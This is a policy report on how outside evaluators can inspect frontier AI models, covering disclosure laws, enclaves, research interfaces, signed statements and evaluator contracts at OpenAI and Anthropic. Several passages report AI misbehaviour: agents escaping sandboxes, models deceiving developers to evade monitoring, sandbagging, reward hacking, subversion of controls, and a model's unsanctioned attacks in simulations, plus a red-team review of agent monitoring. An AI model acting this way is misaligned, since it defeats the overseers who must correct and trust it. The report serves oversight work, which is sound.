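Antitrust law may allow companies to share model internals, but it does not require them to. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some disclosure, but mostly of documents about a model rather than its internals.

| Text | Legal force | Who is shown what | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, and enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office can request technical documents and access to the model; the public gets a summary of the training data | Most technical documents, from the public; officials must protect trade secrets |
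| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The AI Office gets a safety framework and a report on each model; outside evaluators get access suited to their tests | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires; from the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The public gets a safety framework and a report on each new model; the state gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | From the public, trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
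| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The public gets a safety framework; the state gets incident reports within 72 hours | Broadly the same as in California |

The EU AI Act requires the most disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must keep records of the architecture, the number of weights, the training methods, the origin of the data and the computing power used. The European Commission's AI Office can ask to see these records. OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out most of these facts.

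Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. This wording seems broad enough to include weights and activations, though the Act does not mention them here. A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

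The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers evaluators in more detail than the Act does. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. If a test needs it, evaluators' access can include activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, as well as versions of the model with few safety restrictions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

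Under the chapter, the developer still picks the evaluators and makes the initial judgement of how much access a test needs. An evaluator that wanted gradients and received only API access could complain to the AI Office but would have no enforceable right of its own to more access.

California's SB 53 places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and their report on each new model must say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can comply by saying that no outsider was involved. If they redact anything, they must keep the original for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

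SB 53 also covers some of what happens inside a company. Developers must summarize for the state's emergency office the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report certain incidents within 15 days, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law protects employees with safety responsibilities who report serious dangers to the authorities. But it does not entitle the state to the transcripts or checkpoints behind an incident report, so officials may have to rely on the company's description.

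As amended in 2026, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a new office to oversee developers.

### Bills that would bring in outside reviewers

California legislators have proposed ways to organise outside reviews. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. A certifier could require access to model internals, but developers might choose whichever certifier asked for least. AB 1405, from the same year, would have AI auditors register with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

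In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create federal safety rules and require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. Infocom reports that OpenAI supports both the bill and a separate Senate proposal to let the Secretary of Commerce order safety tests before a model's release. Either could make a voluntary agreement on testing unnecessary. But a law could require developers to submit models for testing without requiring them to share weights or training records. If it did not specify what access evaluators must get, a developer could offer an API and argue that it had complied.

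### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court.

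The accord includes Meta, which rejected the EU code, and an external auditor could in principle examine more than California's SB 53 requires a company to reveal. But a company that later restricted its auditor's access under the accord would risk only its reputation and its relations with the White House, while California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

### Is there a right to look inside?

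None of the EU, California and New York laws gives independent evaluators a right to white-box access. The closest is the Commission's power under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which an evaluator can use only if the Commission appoints it. METR could not invoke the Act to demand Anthropic's activations, and neither could a university researcher or a rival company. Without a Commission appointment, evaluators see what developers agree to show them under private contracts.

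## How can a trusted outsider inspect internals without taking them away?

A developer has less reason to refuse an evaluator who leaves with a finding instead of a copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already give financial auditors and potential buyers a controlled look at sensitive information. AI evaluators can get similar access through a restricted interface, at a desk in the company's office, or inside specially protected hardware. For some questions, a mathematical proof or a signed statement may be enough. These methods differ in how well they protect the company's secrets and any secrets the evaluator may have.

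### Why evaluators have secrets

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the problem with four sets of information. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when

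P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need activations that the company keeps secret. The company may want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to read the evaluator's prompts, which the evaluator wants to hide.

Those prompts lose their value if they end up in training data. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a 500-question test, but has also memorised the answers to 100 of the questions. It will get those 100 right, along with 40% of the other 400, and score 52%. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

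A leaked safety test can also make a model look safer than it is. If the company trains the model to refuse the exact prompts in the test, the model may still answer similar ones. Even knowing only how the evaluator calculates the score can help a company inflate it. For example, a filter that blocks every request will score 100% on a test that only counts how many dangerous requests it stops.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout. Some tests also contain dangerous information, for example about cyberattacks, which is another reason to keep them secret.

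Some developers promise not to retain the data certain customers send, but evaluators have no clear way to check whether they keep that promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their most secret set off the company's servers.

Evaluators can also miss problems when they keep their methods secret. Anthropic once said that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour in a model if it had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. But they would prefer that developers give evaluators more access and information, rather than that evaluators reveal their tests, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows.

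### Five methods compared

| Method | What the evaluator sends | What runs where | What comes back | Whom each side must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Prompts, probes or training examples | The model, on the company's servers | Selected internal values, or scores computed from them | The evaluator trusts the company to run the right model and not keep the tests; the company trusts the evaluator with the results | Engineers' time to build and supervise it |
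| On-site work | People | Searches and tests, on the company's machines | A report that the company has checked for secrets | The evaluator trusts the company to show complete records; the company trusts the evaluator not to repeat secrets | Staff time on both sides |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted tests and scoring code | Both sides' files, in protected hardware | Agreed scores | Both trust the chip maker, and trust it not to collude with the cloud provider | Complicated preparation, slightly slower computing |
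| Cryptographic proof | A prompt, or a claim to prove | The model and a proving program, on the company's servers | A proof that the evaluator can check | Both trust the mathematics and the software | Far too much computing for a large model |
| Signed statement | A precise question | The company's own investigation | An answer with an official's signature | The evaluator trusts the company | Little, unless the answer is false |

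### Research interfaces

A research interface is an API that lets outsiders study a model's internals as well as its text output. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model detects that it is being tested even when its output doesn't mention it. The evaluator uploads 2,000 prompts, each labelled as a test or as ordinary use, and a program that trains a probe. The company's server runs the prompts, records the activations from one layer, trains the probe and returns its score, while the weights and activations stay on the server.

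The same interface could offer fine-tuning. The evaluator would send training examples, the server would train a separate copy of the model, and the evaluator would query that copy until the company deleted it.

Output probabilities are a simpler addition that saves evaluators many queries. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses 70% of the time. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs 84 queries to estimate that rate with a standard error of five percentage points. An interface that returns the probability of each option gives the rate in one query.

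Evaluators already have parts of such an interface. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API that returned the model's raw chain of thought, and also had access to a version that OpenAI called "railfree". METR's description of its access does not mention activations. Goodfire may soon get more access than this. According to Mowshowitz, it will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software platform to analyse model internals.

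Outsiders can also study training data through an interface. The nonprofit OpenMined builds tools for studying data without copying it. Working with the research group EleutherAI, it used its PySyft software to investigate a language model's private training set, which stayed on EleutherAI's own machines. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that OpenMined has also worked with the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online.

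Bucknall and colleagues note that an evaluator can check such data for a copyright violation by asking whether it contains a particular passage. Finding every kind of harmful material requires freer exploration, because evaluators can't search for passages they haven't thought of.

Research interfaces protect the company much better than the evaluator. The company can read every prompt, and one proposal for a flexible interface requires it to read and approve all of the evaluator's code before running it. The evaluator must also trust that the company is running the same model its customers use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model an identifier that reveals nothing else about it.

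### METR and Redwood's pilot review at OpenAI

Outsiders can't tell through an interface to a model whether the company monitors every copy its staff are running. In 2026, OpenAI let two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate that question in its offices. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the review, which lasted from 21 July to 11 August.

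They mainly wanted to estimate what share of its internal agent activity OpenAI monitored, and to assess whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. OpenAI gave them access to its internal code and documents, and to the monitor's prompts and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

OpenAI protected this material by having someone accompany the two researchers on site and having them work on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These rules make it hard to carry away a file, but the researchers could still remember what they had read.

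The researchers found several flaws in the monitoring and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's research and security staff. OpenAI said it had since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The review covered the monitoring in place up to 21 July, including during the Hugging Face breach, but not the changes OpenAI was still making.

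The public received only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

This let OpenAI find weaknesses with little effort, since it took six weeks of outsiders' work plus the time its own staff spent on interviews and supervision. Everyone else benefited less, because they could learn that the monitoring had flaws but not how serious the remaining ones were. A short return visit with the same access could have settled whether the patches worked.

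Evaluators who work on-site have almost no privacy, since the company can record everything that happens on its own devices. This would matter a great deal if they brought a secret set of test questions, but it matters little when they are looking for flaws they intend to report to the company anyway.

Charnock and colleagues list more safeguards that AI companies could borrow from other industries: reading rooms for documents, background checks, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and logs of which files a visitor opened. They also recommend appointing one employee to coordinate the evaluation, because safeguards take up staff time.

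Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the evaluator's team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. But an evaluator who saw only summaries could not go back to the originals, as METR's team could when its AI agents misread some of the Hugging Face transcripts.

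### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a separate temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

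Software inside the enclave could copy the evaluator's questions and send them out despite the encryption, so both sides check the software before they send anything. The enclave computes and signs a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Either side can build the same software from public source code and check whether its hashes match. Each request for the signed hashes includes a new random number, so nobody can pass off an old response as a new one.

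Trask and colleagues use enclaves for what they call a double-blind evaluation:

1. One side rents a cloud computer with an enclave. It can switch the computer off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both sides check the signed hashes.
3. If they need to fit their code together, each can supply a mock model or a mock test for the other to practise on.
4. The company uploads its weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code. Both use encrypted connections.
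5. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved.
6. The evaluator receives the overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

The fifth step is difficult because the code that runs a model may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out the secret parts. The enclave restricts the blacked-out code to a list of approved functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out. The evaluator doesn't learn how the model works but knows that the code can't leak the questions.

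The final score gives away very little. A whole number from 0 to 100 contains less than seven bits of information, compared with eight trillion in a one-terabyte file of weights. But a score alone may not be enough for the evaluator, who can't check the grading without seeing the answers. When OpenAI tested Claude in 2025, it read the answers and found that its automated grader had made mistakes.

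### How large a model an enclave has handled

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the first test, a tiny trial that OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model with at most 1.5 billion weights, as a stand-in for its own. According to Trask and colleagues, the test data was five rows from a set of biology questions. Bucknall and colleagues add that the set-up revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

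In August 2026, Google announced the first such test in which both sides had real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Its partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, the auditing institute AVERI and the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an inexpensive Google model, on private MLCommons questions and on prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

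Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The pilot used cloud machines with a single Nvidia H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, it can hold at most 80 billion weights, and fewer in practice because activations also take up memory.

Enclaves slow a model down only slightly. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. The larger model slows down less because the enclave has to encrypt data moving between the processor and the AI chip, and a larger model spends a smaller share of its time moving data.

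An enclave on one chip may be much less informative for the largest models, which run on many chips at once, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Newer hardware reduces this problem. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection also covers the links between the chips in one system (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Neither pilot tested a developer's most capable model, and both dealt only with answers to prompts. An enclave could run a probe on activations in much the same way, but an evaluator would have to show that this works.

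### Who could still cheat

An enclave is safe only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not work together against its users, and if the chip's cryptographic keys stay secret. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail that extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD machines using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the server.

This is a problem for the Google pilot because Google both owned the model and ran the cloud service, so the evaluators were hiding their questions from the company that physically controlled the computers. Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the questions, and it had little reason to risk an attack to get a set of benchmark questions. An evaluator with a more valuable test could ask for a cloud provider that has no stake in the model, but then the developer would have to put its weights on another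 company's computers and rely on the same hardware to protect them.

Even a perfect enclave does not show that the company uploaded the model its customers use.

### Cryptographic proofs

To help with that last problem, the company can give the evaluator a hash of the weights before the test. If the company then changes even one weight, the hash will no longer match. Hashing takes very little computing and reveals nothing useful about the model. But the hash can't show whether a remote server is running the file it identifies.

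A zero-knowledge proof could also show that the answer came from weights with the agreed hash. The company would run the evaluator's prompt and use a second program to turn every step of the calculation into equations and produce a short proof from them. The evaluator could check the proof without seeing the weights, and a company that had used a different model would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

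Such proofs take a lot of computing. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proofs for 1,000 answers would take about 250 hours, even if each answer needed only one proof. Frontier models are probably much larger. Proving that a company trained a model in a certain way would be harder still, because training repeats such calculations over trillions of tokens.

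Other cryptographic methods aim to hide the evaluator's prompts as well. In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its numbers into random-looking shares and sends them to different servers. The number 7, for example, could become 52 and −45. The servers calculate with the shares, and nobody learns the original numbers unless the servers pool their shares. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with seven billion weights, so an answer of 300 tokens would take 25 hours. Homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted numbers, is also far too slow for models of this size.

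These figures are two or three years old, and researchers have been working on faster methods. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought such tools had to become more efficient before companies could rely on them at scale. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that two proposals for auditing with zero-knowledge proofs assume the model's owner can see the whole audit, so even fast versions would not keep the evaluator's tests secret.

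Hashes and signatures are practical for a frontier model, but full proofs of what it computed are not practical for now. A proof might be practical for something much smaller, such as a filter that screens requests.

### Signed statements

Sometimes the easiest way to learn a fact is to ask the company. An evaluator could search months of training records to find out whether a developer ever trained a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, or a senior employee who knows the answer could put it in a signed statement. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to questions METR had first asked for its review of four companies.

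According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI attests to it in a signed statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

A company that signs a false statement takes a legal risk. California's SB 53, for example, forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But an honest statement can still be wrong. OpenAI missed several signs that its agents were escaping their sandboxes, so before July 2026 an official might have sincerely signed a statement that the sandboxes were working. So an evaluator should ask what the company checked as well as what it believes.

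Spot checks make it riskier for a company to sign false statements. Suppose it signs 40 statements and the evaluator checks eight, chosen at random, against internal records. If five of the 40 are false, the evaluator has a 69% chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 20%, so the evaluator should always check the statements that matter most.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits on a scale of four assurance levels, based partly on how much the audits rely on the company's word. They place the best current practice at level 1. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which would give auditors more access to non-public information and make them less reliant on company statements. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to affect the conclusions. They do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

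### Government testers

A government institute can be a trusted outsider because it does not sell models and its staff may face criminal penalties for leaks. In the United States, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authorisation can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year. A government can also test for dangers, such as a model helping with biological weapons, that it would not want to describe to a private evaluator or even to the developer.

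In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to OpenAI's 2025 account of this work, UK AISI has received OpenAI models with some restrictions removed, as well as details of the companies' filters. It could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitor, which helped its testers see why an attack had failed.

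The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers make their models more secure. The institutes can also test a model without its usual protections. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers. According to The Next Web, the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off.

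The institutes mostly received models to query and information about safeguards, and none of this access was white-box. It suits their main task of finding dangerous abilities and ways around the filters, but they could not use it to learn how training had produced a fault. Their access also depends on each company's cooperation at the time.

Government institutes also have to protect what they receive. UK AISI published an update in October 2026 on security changes to its testing environment and the work remaining. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' models and other people's data. If the collaboration succeeds, a government could run a classified test in an enclave without showing the questions to the developer.

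### The least access for four safety questions

The British defence and security institute RUSI (2026) made a matrix of the kinds of access and their risks. A company and an evaluator planning a review also need to decide what they want to find out, because many questions require only a small part of a model's internals.

| Safety question | Least access that could answer it | Protection that fits | What the evaluator takes away |
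|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model help make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed? | Queries to a helpful-only version, with output probabilities | An enclave, or a government institute as the tester | Scores |
| Does the model recognise tests without mentioning them? | Activations from one layer, and the ability to steer them | A research interface that runs the probe on the company's servers | Probe scores, and answers with and without steering |
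| Did training reward cheating? | A random sample of training tasks, with their rewards and transcripts | On-site work on company devices | Findings that leave out the tasks themselves |
| Does the company monitor all of its internal agents? | Computing records, the monitor's code and settings, and interviews with engineers | On-site work, with signed statements about systems the evaluator could not inspect | An estimate of coverage, and a private list of gaps |

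For the biological question, the evaluator should be able to ask for fine-tuning if the scores look suspiciously low, because queries to a helpful-only model might not reveal sandbagging.

The probe for test recognition may also need access to more than one layer. The evaluator could first try it on prompts with known labels, and ask for more layers only if the probe does badly. Using more prompts might make up for some of the missing access, as it did in some of Goyal and colleagues' experiments.

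The number of training tasks an evaluator needs to see depends on how common the fault is. If 30% of the tasks reward cheating, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include one that does. If only 1% do, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. A company with 100,000 tasks could therefore let an evaluator look for a fault this rare by showing 0.3% of its tasks. The evaluator has to choose the sample, since the company could leave out the tasks it was worried about.

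The monitoring question needs a different kind of sample, drawn from records of what the company's computers were doing. A sample from the monitor's own logs would always show 100% coverage, because the logs leave out any runs the monitor missed. If the evaluator picks 400 agent runs at random from the computer records and finds that the company monitored 380 of them, coverage is about 95%, give or take two percentage points.

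## Who decides what outside evaluators see and publish?

Enclaves and company-owned laptops help stop evaluators from taking secrets, but companies and evaluators decide by contract which questions an evaluator may ask, which employees will answer them, and how much of the evidence the public will read. Between September and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved from sweeping promises about embedded evaluators to actual arrangements, and OpenAI's agreements offer less than its chief executive had promised.

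### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example. He too promised "employee level" access. Amodei also said that month that evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Days after Altman's statement, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

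An evaluator with an employee's access could follow a training run while it was happening and see how the company used its models internally. Outsiders had usually received much less access. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had let outside teams apply their own methods to early checkpoints before a release, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Those teams mostly arrived near the end of a model's development.

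But "employee-level access" has no fixed meaning. A salesperson at OpenAI, for example, presumably sees very little of how the company trains its models. METR gave a more exact standard in October, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes. Under that standard, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee who studies similar questions.

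"Editorial independence" is just as vague. It could mean that evaluators may state any conclusion, or that they may also publish their evidence. OpenAI's other statements in September suggest the narrower meaning. It wanted evaluators to control their findings but companies to be able to protect sensitive information. It also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing began.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models. According to Reuters, the signatories want independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. Protection matters because a company can leave a critical report uncensored and still punish its authors by not inviting them back.

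### The October negotiations

Within weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more control than their promises had suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets. Fear of leaks to rivals also prompted the proposals to have employees watch the evaluators and to bar anyone from working inside two companies at once.

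METR has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if the companies did adopt a rule against working at two of them, it must apply to individual staff rather than whole organisations.

On 5 October, both companies still wanted strict editorial control, according to Reuters' sources. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position in its talks with some evaluators.

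Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about control did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which is not a full denial. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models worked.

A right to comment would be enough for Anthropic to catch a new evaluator's mistakes. A right of approval would also let it block a report that was correct but unwelcome. The evaluators subject to that power would be those with the most to gain from pleasing Anthropic, because they are trying to earn the freedom that METR already has.

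OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But METR and Redwood did not have that right in their summer pilot at OpenAI, The Straits Times reported later in October.

Reuters also saw a contract that a company already uses with some evaluators. It can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely impose such terms on the firms they work with, but in a safety review the confidential material may be the main evidence. An evaluator bound by this contract could be allowed to call a training method dangerous but not to describe it.

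### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the breach. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody specified what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

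Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be treated the same way.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three fired researchers described in an open letter to the company's safety leadership, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

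Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that. Most outside commentators believed the researchers, according to Mowshowitz, but few of them can have seen evidence of what the three disclosed.

The two accounts may overlap, because an answer that helps an evaluator may also break a confidentiality rule, and a company's contact with the evaluator has to decide every day how much to explain. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what information was shared and whether anyone had authorised it. Neither side has made those details public.

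The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it has not, and it announced new work with METR less than six weeks after their letter. Their other fear, that employees would withhold information from evaluators, is harder to test. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

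California's SB 53 offers these employees limited help. It protects people who report serious dangers to the authorities, which do not include private evaluators such as METR.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings, according to Reuters. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator under Anthropic's rules, Anthropic could approve its reports before publication. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

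METR's arrangement was clearer. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had granted METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems by 16 October. This access did not include the model architecture, but it comes close to the standard METR had proposed.

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, an Italian report on OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, suggests that Anthropic had the idea but OpenAI acted on it first. The October grant to METR suggests that OpenAI was not first. However, OpenAI has been more specific in public than Anthropic about what each of its evaluators will examine.

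### OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to look for what they call subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the rules and controls on itself or later models.

Apollo and OpenAI agreed on four claims to test. Mowshowitz quotes them:

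- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

For the first of the work's two stages, OpenAI will provide Apollo with selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results. Apollo will also see records of the changes engineers made during training and of the behaviour that monitors flagged. OpenAI will supply the tools and computing power for Apollo's own tests. This access covers much of the evidence Apollo asked for in July, when it argued for assessing whole training runs.

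The agreement covers only the models, periods and questions that both sides have accepted. Within those limits, OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News.

That promise is useful but hard to enforce, because some facts are both unfavourable and commercially valuable. Suppose Apollo asks for the training tasks that taught a model to deceive its grader. The tasks would embarrass OpenAI, and a rival could also train on them. OpenAI could refuse on grounds of intellectual property without breaking its promise, and Apollo would have no way to tell whether OpenAI was protecting its intellectual property or avoiding embarrassment.

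OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. Boise State Public Radio reports that the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone outside the approved group who contacts them. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

What an evaluator learns can depend on which staff it speaks to. Suppose 100 engineers worked on a training run and five of them know that some of its tasks rewarded deception. If Apollo picked ten engineers at random, it would have a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. If OpenAI picked ten senior people who knew the run only from summaries, the chance could be zero, even if OpenAI wasn't trying to hide anything. Apollo has the right to suggest names, but this helps only if it already knows whom to suggest.

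The rule makes it harder for an engineer to raise a problem quietly, because Apollo must tell OpenAI about the contact before discussing anything of substance with the engineer. After the October dismissals, some engineers may prefer to say nothing. Those whom OpenAI has approved may feel safer than before, because they have written permission to talk.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on the remaining three claims. Each must set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for them just because a finding is unfavourable.

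Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can judge them. It may also describe the conditions it worked under, and it considers OpenAI's consent to this essential to the deal, according to TecnoAndroid. METR had a similar right in its report on Anthropic.

### The other three agreements

METR has more freedom than Apollo, but within a narrower area. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement-learning run for METR to study. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, search the records and design experiments to provoke bad behaviour, and it can change its plans as it learns more. METR can therefore look for problems that nobody at OpenAI has thought of, while Apollo will test claims fixed in advance.

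Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment would be "less expansive" than one METR had proposed in October. In a second assessment, METR will examine whether OpenAI's monitors can recognise dangerous behaviour. Its scope was still under discussion in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

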